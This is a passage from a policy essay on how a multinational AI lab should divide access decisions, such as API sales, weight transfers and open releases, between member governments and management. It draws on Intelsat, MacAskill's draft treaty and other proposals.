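Winter-Levy and colleagues consider the premium together with the speed of AI progress. They expect the United States to have the incentive and the capacity to restrict its best systems where progress is fast and the gap is large, and they regard the June ban as an early sign of this. They also advise other countries to look for positions in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. A joint lab could therefore lose by excluding a country that makes an essential part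 for its data centres, even if the premium is large.

The premium also differs between tasks, as Kimi K3's uneven results showed. A joint lab that led only in hacking would gain little by refusing to sell help with web design, but might gain a lot by restricting its cyber tools. EFAI would probably have no premium at first, so it would be competing for customers rather than choosing among them.

Open models typically trail closed ones by about half a year, so the price premium on any one model soon shrinks. The lab can charge most in the first months after training, but commercial pressure is probably most dangerous then, because its testers know least about what the model can do.

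### Does revenue corrupt the lab or protect it?

Critics of a commercial joint lab can point out that dependence on sales gives it reasons to shorten its tests, loosen filters that annoy customers and accept doubtful buyers. In the June dispute, Anthropic had reasonable technical objections to withdrawing Fable 5, but it had launched the model only days earlier, in the quarter when it expected its first operating profit. People outside the company can't tell how much money influenced its position. A joint lab that sold its models would raise the same doubt whenever it declined to withdraw one.

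The opposing argument is that a lab without revenue must please whoever funds it. A single finance minister can threaten to withdraw a lab's funding, which thousands of customers could not easily coordinate to do. The United States would hold 52% of the equity in MacAskill's project and invest in proportion, so a hostile Congress could stop the work by withholding money. Leicht worries that Washington would try to buy off individual members of his coalition, and that voters would tire of paying.

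Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* describes Anthropic's confrontation with the US Department of War over the military use of Claude. The department blacklisted the company, which still expected its revenue to more than double the next quarter. A lab with no other customers would have found it very hard to resist the department. But revenue didn't protect Anthropic from the June order, because a government can use its laws as well as its budget.

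A commercial lab can also turn down revenue. When Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in 2025, it gave up paying customers to keep its models away from a government it distrusted. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that labs always put revenue first, because Anthropic had plenty of other buyers and some of the companies it shut out were its competitors. A joint lab in its first difficult year might choose differently.

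Revenue could make an established lab more independent of its founding governments, but it can't free a new one from them. Leicht expects his project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model, so it would have little to sell before then. Even Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, sustained for a year, would cover only about a third of the project's annual budget.

### Reducing the pressure

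Members could cap their own returns, as Intelsat's members did. If a government can earn little more than the interest on a loan, it has less reason to press for a risky sale. But members could still lose money under a cap. Intelsat paid its investors' return only after all other costs and could ask them for more capital if its income fell short, so they still had a reason to want enough customers. Caps are also hard to keep when a lab needs more capital. OpenAI limited its investors' returns but dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring. Governments could accept a low cap more easily than private investors, who would have little reason to risk money on a trillion-dollar training run for the return on a safe loan.

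COMSAT's terms, which were costs plus a fixed fee for a limited period, are a good starting point for the contractor. A contractor paid this way gains nothing from each sale, but it also has little reason to keep costs down, so Intelsat's board reviewed COMSAT's costs periodically. A joint lab should also bar a contractor that sells a competing model from choosing customers for the lab's own model.

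A more ambitious remedy is to have a sales company find customers and negotiate prices while a separate body decides which models to offer and with what safeguards. Intelsat has worked somewhat like this since 2001. The private company sells satellite services, and a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, oversees its duties to maintain global coverage, serve customers who depend on it and provide non-discriminatory access. When the satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in July 2025, ITSO's oversight extended to the new owner.

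That oversight has limits. The member states kept a shared claim to the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the company uses, but ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* records that they have lost several of these positions. The national authority responsible for registering one position asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment protecting such positions took effect in January 2017. A joint lab's release body should therefore keep the weights under its own control and give the sales company only a service that the body can withdraw. The members should settle this before they sell any shares, especially if they follow Leicht's suggestion of partly privatising a successful lab.

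The release body also needs money that doesn't depend on sales, or it will face the same pressure as the sales staff. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their resources at the start, in a form that a departing government can't take back. He proposes this to hold the coalition together, but the early funding would also let the lab postpone a release for six months without running out of money.

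The lab could protect outsiders from companies in the member states by promising to charge outsiders no more than it charges those companies for the same service. Unlike Intelsat's single rate, this ceiling would let the lab offer poorer countries a discount. The lab would have to watch for resale, because a large discount in one country would attract the middlemen who already resell access to Claude.

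## Which access decisions member states should keep

A lab that depends on sales has a reason to approve requests it should refuse, so member states can't safely leave every access decision to its management. They also can't make every decision themselves, because a successful model could attract thousands of applications a week, and ministers are slow and have their own industries to protect. Before the first application arrives, the members need to agree which decisions they will keep, because a government that already has a favourite applicant will argue about the rules with that applicant in mind.

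To choose which access decisions to keep, member states can rely mostly on four tests for each kind of decision: whether the lab can undo it, how much capability it passes on, who receives that capability, and whether it commits the members to a foreign policy position.

### Can the lab undo it?

The lab can undo a decision if it can later stop the recipient from using the model and the recipient keeps little of value. It can usually undo giving a new customer access by closing the account, but it can never undo publishing the weights.

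As with Urenco's centrifuges, the members can still approve a transfer of the weights after a refusal. A director can correct a reversible mistake, and the members can dismiss a director who makes too many, but neither remedy brings back a copy of the weights. The members' only real control over such a transfer is therefore to vote on it beforehand. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes its own GLM models, so their argument is unlikely to come from hostility towards openness.

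The main objection is that delay does irreversible damage too. Open models trail the frontier by about half a year. If the governing body meets every three months, an application that arrives the day after a meeting waits for about half of that time, and by then the customer may have gone elsewhere. This is a strong objection to voting on API accounts, but a much weaker one to voting on copies of the weights, because most applicants can use the API while the members decide. An applicant that needs the model on a ship or a secret network would have to wait, and the members should accept that delay.

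### How much capability passes?

The relevant measure is how much more the recipient could do with the access than with the best model already available to it. A copy of a highly capable model adds very little if the recipient can download an equally good one for free.

A larger gain in capability makes a wrong access decision more harmful. Member governments would have to deal with that harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks or an outbreak of disease, so they should decide how much risk to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, but that this depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk. Evaluators can't determine how many break-ins a government should tolerate by measuring how often a model breaks into a test network.

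However, the most capable model is also the one customers want most. If every request for it goes to a vote, they will buy from a company that answers the same day. Ministers are also poorly placed to interpret test results. Members can avoid most of these problems by voting on the model instead of on each customer. They would set capability thresholds in advance, such as being able to take over a simulated company network unaided, and staff would run the tests. A model could go on sale immediately unless it crossed a threshold, in which case members would have to vote first.

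The thresholds should depend on the form of access. Tse and colleagues argue for stricter thresholds before an open release, because a closed model's filters and access limits reduce the risk. The same model could therefore be safe enough to sell through an API but too dangerous to release openly. The lab will still lose some customers while it waits for votes on its strongest models, and the members should budget for that.

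### Who receives it?

The recipient includes anyone who could force the applicant to hand over what it gets, such as a bank's government, if the bank holds a local copy of the model.

The risk from a copy of the model depends on who holds it, since a contract restrains a bank far better than an army. Member states should decide which kinds of recipient are acceptable, because judging foreign governments is their responsibility, as it is with testers. Staff should then check whether an applicant belongs to one of those kinds.

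Customers can evade these checks, as resellers of access to Claude have shown, and a government could misuse the test to shut out its own companies' competitors. Evasion makes the test less useful for API accounts than for copies of the weights, which go to a few recipients that inspectors can visit. To limit misuse, members should define acceptable recipients by ownership, legal control and purpose, and never vote on whether a named company gets ordinary API access. A government that wanted to exclude one Korean carmaker would then have to persuade the other members to exclude every carmaker in Korea.

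### Does it commit the members' foreign policy?

A decision commits the members' foreign policy if other governments would reasonably treat it as an act of the member states. Examples include adding a country to the list of approved customers and giving one side in a border dispute a better cyber tool than the other has.

Other governments will hold the member states responsible for a decision about a country's access to the model, even if the lab signs the contract. The lab's director has no mandate from any country's voters to make or offend an ally, and only the governments can promise that they will stand by the decision for ten years. Member states should keep these decisions even when the capability is modest and the lab could withdraw access, because withdrawing it would also be a diplomatic act.

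Once an access decision becomes a diplomatic matter, one member can hold it up to win a concession on something unrelated, such as fishing rights, and a minister can describe almost any contract as foreign policy. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a project that the United States would lead with its allies, and warns that the usual voting systems risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the United States would consult its allies and then decide for itself, leaving them free to complain or leave. That may well be all the United States would accept, but allies with no vote have not kept any access decisions for themselves, and threatening to leave the project is a disproportionate way to object to one customer.

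The members can reduce the risk of one government holding up decisions to extract concessions by using a vote that no single government can block and by keeping the list of reserved decisions short. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) explains that raising the required majority makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but also makes each state less likely to be on the losing side. International organisations usually save their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to their constitutions. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, requires 70% of the votes for investment decisions and 85% for changes to members' quotas or amendments to its founding agreement.

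Intelsat's founders limited how long a minority could block certain urgent decisions. The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) let a simple majority settle most questions, and the United States held that majority alone. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. For certain urgent matters, including contracts and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points if there was no decision after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5% of the votes, so, as Forethought explains, the Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but couldn't block it permanently. Intelsat's committee took most of its decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone knew how a vote would end.

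A joint lab could copy this rule for budgets and for offering a model for sale, but it should not apply the rule to weights. Intelsat needed a satellite in orbit by a certain date, so it could not leave decisions unresolved. If the lab's members can't agree to send a model's weights abroad, the weights should stay where they are.

### Combining the tests

None of the tests is enough alone. Letting a researcher query the model is as irreversible as leaking a file, because the researcher will remember the answers, but ministers clearly should not have to vote on it. A reasonable rule is for member states to keep a decision if it is irreversible and adds materially to what the recipient can do, or if it commits their foreign policy. How closely they need to examine the decision then depends on the recipient. They can approve banks in friendly countries as a group, but they should consider each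 army separately.

### One vote for many transactions

Under class approval, member states vote on a category of requests, and staff approve the requests that fit it. This is a middle course between voting on every request and leaving them all to management.

Intelsat worked partly in this way. The general standards for approving earth stations (the ground equipment that connects to a satellite) and the rate of charge were among the fourteen matters that needed the higher vote. The committee also had to approve each station, but only by an ordinary majority. Governments whose votes mattered only under the stricter rule could therefore influence the conditions of access, but not each decision that applied them. A joint lab would go further by letting its staff make the individual decisions.

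A class approval for API sales might let companies in forty listed countries use any model below a set danger threshold, up to a daily request limit, if they pass an ownership check. Staff could then open an account for a Chilean insurer the same morning it applied. If the insurer had a parent company in an unlisted country, or wanted the cyber filters turned off, the class approval would not cover its application, and staff would have to refuse it or send it to the member states.

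Setting conditions for each category of applicant in advance answers much of the objection about delay, because members deliberate before customers are waiting. It also makes it harder for a government to block one applicant to extract concessions, since it would have to reopen the whole category and annoy every partner whose companies sell to that category. Applicants can read the conditions and estimate their chances before they apply.

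A class that members wrote for this year's model could also cover next year's far stronger one, so it should refer to tested abilities, not a product name. Ten thousand accounts that are each acceptable could together use up the chips that members' own hospitals need, so the total needs a cap. Management could also stretch the definitions when sales are poor. Giving each class an expiry date helps with all three problems, but every renewal gives a member another chance to withhold its consent until it wins a concession. The sixty-day rule would help here, combined with a lower majority for renewing a class that has caused no trouble.

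The members also need to see how staff use their discretion. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that frontier labs publish a register of decisions for every release, arguing that competitors would learn about a lab's governance but little about its models' capabilities. A joint lab could keep a similar register for access, recording the class each approval falls under, who signed it and the reasons for any refusal. Members would see the full register, and the public would see a summary without customers' names. The register should include refusals because a director who turns away a friendly government can do diplomatic damage, even though the lab can reverse the decision the next day.

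Class approval suits API accounts much better than copies of the weights, because approving local copies as a class could lead to several irreversible mistakes before anyone noticed the first.

### What MacAskill would reserve

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, separates major decisions from all others. Four of the major ones directly concern outsiders' access:

- when to deploy a model;
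- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property, with the right to commercialise it, to private companies;
- whether a non-member state is in good standing.

The other decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits apply to the values and instructions the developer gives it, whether to exclude a willing new member, enforcement, and treaty amendments. The list is short because, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaving daily control to the United States should make the project less bureaucratic and easier for Washington to accept.

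The four access decisions fit the tests well. Releasing weights is irreversible, and a commercial licence lets a company make many later choices. Whether a state is in good standing is clearly a foreign policy question. Deployment is the least obvious fit, because a lab can withdraw a model from sale, but one vote on deployment determines what a great many people can do. That vote works like a class approval, though the draft doesn't require members to specify who may buy the model or with what safeguards.

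The list of reserved decisions leaves out individual customers, prices and evaluation access. Leaving out individual customers is sensible, since governments shouldn't vote on an insurer's account. Leaving out prices matters more, because a price that nobody in a poor country can pay has the same effect as a refusal. Omitting evaluation access could weaken the reserved decisions. The other founders would vote on whether to deploy a model, but the United States could use its simple majority to decide who tests it and how thoroughly. Their vote would give them much less control if they had to rely on testers they hadn't chosen.

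A local copy for a foreign ministry seems to fit none of the categories. Sending one encrypted copy to one government is not obviously a "release" of the weights, and a ministry isn't a private company. On a literal reading, a simple majority could approve the transfer, so the United States could approve it alone. The gap is probably an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, and it would be easy to close by reserving any transfer of weights out of the project's control.

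### Can the United States pass a major decision alone?

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. He would reserve 10% for states in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other members, including companies. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no vote. A major decision would need two-thirds of the vote share, but who holds power depends on which shares count towards the total, and the note does not specify this.

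| Shares that count | Total | Needed for two-thirds | US share of the total | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 66.7 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for states in good standing | 90 | 60.0 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | 100% |

If every share votes, the United States can block any major decision, because the others hold only 48% between them. It needs nearly 15 more points to pass one. All nine founders together reach 67%, a third of a point above the threshold. The eight founders other than the United States hold a little under 2% each on average, so if one of average size disagreed, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

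If companies buy the whole 23% and the lab leaves their shares out of the count, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass every major decision alone. It could also have this majority when the project starts, whoever eventually buys the 23%, because those shares will not have been sold yet. Some of the most important choices, such as which company develops the AI, are made at that stage.

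It is also uncertain whether the 10% for states in good standing carries votes. The draft promises these states a fraction of the profits but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. If their shares carry no votes, companies would need to hold only 12 of the 23 points for sale to reduce the voting total to 78. The United States' 52 points would then be exactly two-thirds of the total, giving it full control without a treaty amendment.

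The summary of the proposal contains a safeguard against this. Besides the two-thirds vote, a major decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would always need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block it. The draft treaty text omits this condition. MacAskill says he wants to put meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions, so he presumably wants the condition. The omission looks like a slip, but it would matter a great deal in a signed treaty.

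Encryption could partly make up for the missing clause. The summary proposes that, if the technology allows, nobody can decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree, so a release would need six founders whatever the voting rule. This safeguard would not cover votes on good standing or commercial rights, because those decisions can be carried out without a key. The summary also gives every founding member's leader access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If a leader could use a switch alone, any founder could shut down the whole service, including access that every other member had approved. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept these switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

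The simplest fix would be to write the founders' consent into the treaty and define the total as all voting shares already issued. The United States would keep its veto, and the allies would have a veto they could use only together.

### Thresholds in the CERN design

Petropoulos and colleagues grade access by danger but don't say which body moves a model from one grade to the next. Readers have to infer this from the powers the paper gives to several bodies.

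The governments sit on the Member Representative Board, which approves "significant" decisions and gives final approval to a Safety and Security Framework. The framework sets the standards a model must meet before deployment as its abilities pass certain thresholds. The lab's leadership writes it with the Scaling and Deployment Board, a panel of independent experts that also proposes the decisions that go to the governments and audits whether the lab follows its own rules. The leadership places each research programme in the upper or lower security tier.

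In a combined approach, governments would approve the thresholds, management would apply them, and independent experts would check the results. This is close to class approval and gives each group the task it does best. Votes would partly reflect each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues don't specify the size of that supermajority or which access decisions count as major.

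The design gives management more influence than it appears to. Management chooses each programme's security tier without a vote, and the tier affects which outsiders can take part and how freely the results can spread. If management put a dangerous programme in the lower tier, the governments might not hear of the mistake until the next quarterly report. The experts also have a good deal of power over the agenda, since the governments approve what the experts propose. A rule letting a group of member states call for a vote on any model's grade would help with both problems.

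Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest a Responsible Governance Plan, which would set triggers for changing the governance itself. For example, extra oversight could start automatically when the stakes of a model release grow large enough. A joint lab could use such a plan to reserve more decisions for its members as its models improve. It could let management publish weak models but require a member vote once a model passed an agreed score on tests of hacking or biology. The members would agree on the stricter rule before anyone knew which model, or whose customers, it would affect.

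### Leaving the choice to a company

Instead of a joint lab, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies develop AGI while people, funds and governments across the world buy their shares. A company would choose what to sell, to whom, at what price and with what limits on use. Its home government would set the safety rules and could block a deployment or a sale. Other governments could regulate the product in their own countries, vote any shares they owned, or complain through diplomatic channels. They would reserve none of the four access decisions on MacAskill's list.

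Bostrom's best argument is about speed. AI could improve so quickly that rules are out of date before officials finish drafting them, and many decisions will involve facts that nobody foresaw, so somebody competent will need the discretion to act at once. He compares this to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgement because no set of regulations could do it. A company with ordinary shareholders would also be much quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, and investors already understand the law that protects their property.

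The argument is persuasive for repairing a filter or suspending a suspicious account, but much less so for publishing weights or supplying a foreign army, because a lab hardly ever has to make those decisions in an afternoon. Similarly, governments leave battlefield decisions to field commanders but choose the country's allies themselves.

Bostrom describes today's AI industry as a rough approximation of the model he proposes, so the events of June 2026 are some evidence of how that model would treat outsiders. The host government cut off every foreign user of two AI models with one letter, and foreign shareholders' votes could not have overruled it. Bostrom accepts that a host may restrict sales abroad, but he replies that foreign shareholders would at least receive part of the profits and have some say in the company, which is more than a purely national project would give them. That is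 true, but a Japanese pension fund's dividends would do little to help a hospital in Osaka that has lost its diagnostic software.

He isn't strongly committed to the proposal, and it doesn't really address which decisions member states should reserve, because it involves no member states. But it is a useful warning for a joint lab. Each decision the members reserve makes the lab slower than a company that can decide for itself, so they should reserve only those where a vote justifies the delay.

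### Four requests

A university team in Nairobi wants to test the joint lab's newest model for three weeks, including by fine-tuning it on the lab's computers. Management should decide whether to allow this, because the altered copy never leaves the lab, which can delete it afterwards, and staff can end the test at any moment. The lab would still have to apply the members' rules on internet access and monitoring. The members will already have made the foreign policy decision by putting Kenya's institutions on the list of eligible testers. If Kenya weren't on the list, the team would have to wait for the members to vote, however good its researchers were.

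The Chilean insurer's API contract is even easier to decide, because the lab can close the account, the insurer gets the same product as everyone else, and a court can reach its assets. Staff should sign it under a class approval. All three designs would probably lead to the same result, since none of them has governments vote on individual customers. If Chile's health ministry wanted to run every public hospital on the model, however, the members should vote before the lab signs, while refusing is still easy. In practice, that contract would commit them to supply Chile for as long as its hospitals depended on the service.

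The agriculture ministry of another friendly state asks for a local copy to forecast harvests and advise farmers. Although the purpose is harmless, the request calls for as much caution as one from a defence ministry, because both ministries belong to the same government, which could move the machines between them. The lab couldn't retrieve the copy, the state would gain everything the model can do, and no court could reliably enforce the contract. The other member states' neighbours and rivals would also see the transfer as a sign of alliance. This decision fails all four tests, so the members should vote on it separately and require a large majority. Management could meanwhile offer the ministry an API account, which would work just as well for forecasting harvests.

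The last request comes from researchers and startups who want the lab to publish last year's weights. A model's age is a poor guide to its danger. A year-old frontier model is usually weaker than today's best open model, but one from MacAskill's project might still be stronger than anything the public could download. His draft also defines a secure model as one that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. Since tampering defeated the safeguards of every open model that Hossain and colleagues tested, a strict reading of that definition would allow publication only if the model were harmless without its safeguards.

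The members should vote on this release even if the evaluators find that it adds nothing to what criminals can already do, because the evaluators could be wrong and the lab couldn't correct the mistake. Voting would also be little burden, since the question comes up perhaps once a year and a vote would add only a month to a twelve-month wait. A lab well behind the frontier has a better case for a class approval that lets staff publish any model clearly weaker than the best public one on every dangerous task.

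### A possible division of decisions

The division in this table is an inference from the four tests, the three designs and the rules of older international programmes. No government or published proposal has adopted it.

| Decision | Who decides | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries' institutions may test or buy | Member states | Two-thirds vote, with a regular review | Commits foreign policy |
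| Whether a state is in good standing | Member states | Two-thirds vote, with written reasons | Commits foreign policy |
| A test by a team in a listed country | Management | Members' rules on internet access and monitoring | Staff can stop it |
| Putting a model above the danger threshold on sale | Member states | One vote per model, with a lower majority after sixty days | Affects every later sale |
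| An ordinary API account | Management | Class approval, ownership check and entry in the register | Staff can close it |
| An API contract for an essential public service abroad | Member states | Vote before signature | Becomes hard to withdraw |
| Prices | Member states set a ceiling, management sets the rest | No higher than members' companies pay | A high price can amount to a refusal |
| A right to commercialise the model | Member states | Two-thirds vote on each contract | Lets a company choose later customers |
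| A copy of the weights for an outsider | Member states | Two-thirds vote on each copy, and no approval by silence | Irreversible, and passes on the full capability |
| Publishing weights | Member states | Two-thirds vote on each model, or a class approval for clearly weaker ones | Irreversible, and reaches everyone |
| Emergency suspension of any access | Management | Immediate, with a members' review within 30 days | Waiting could do more harm than a mistaken suspension |
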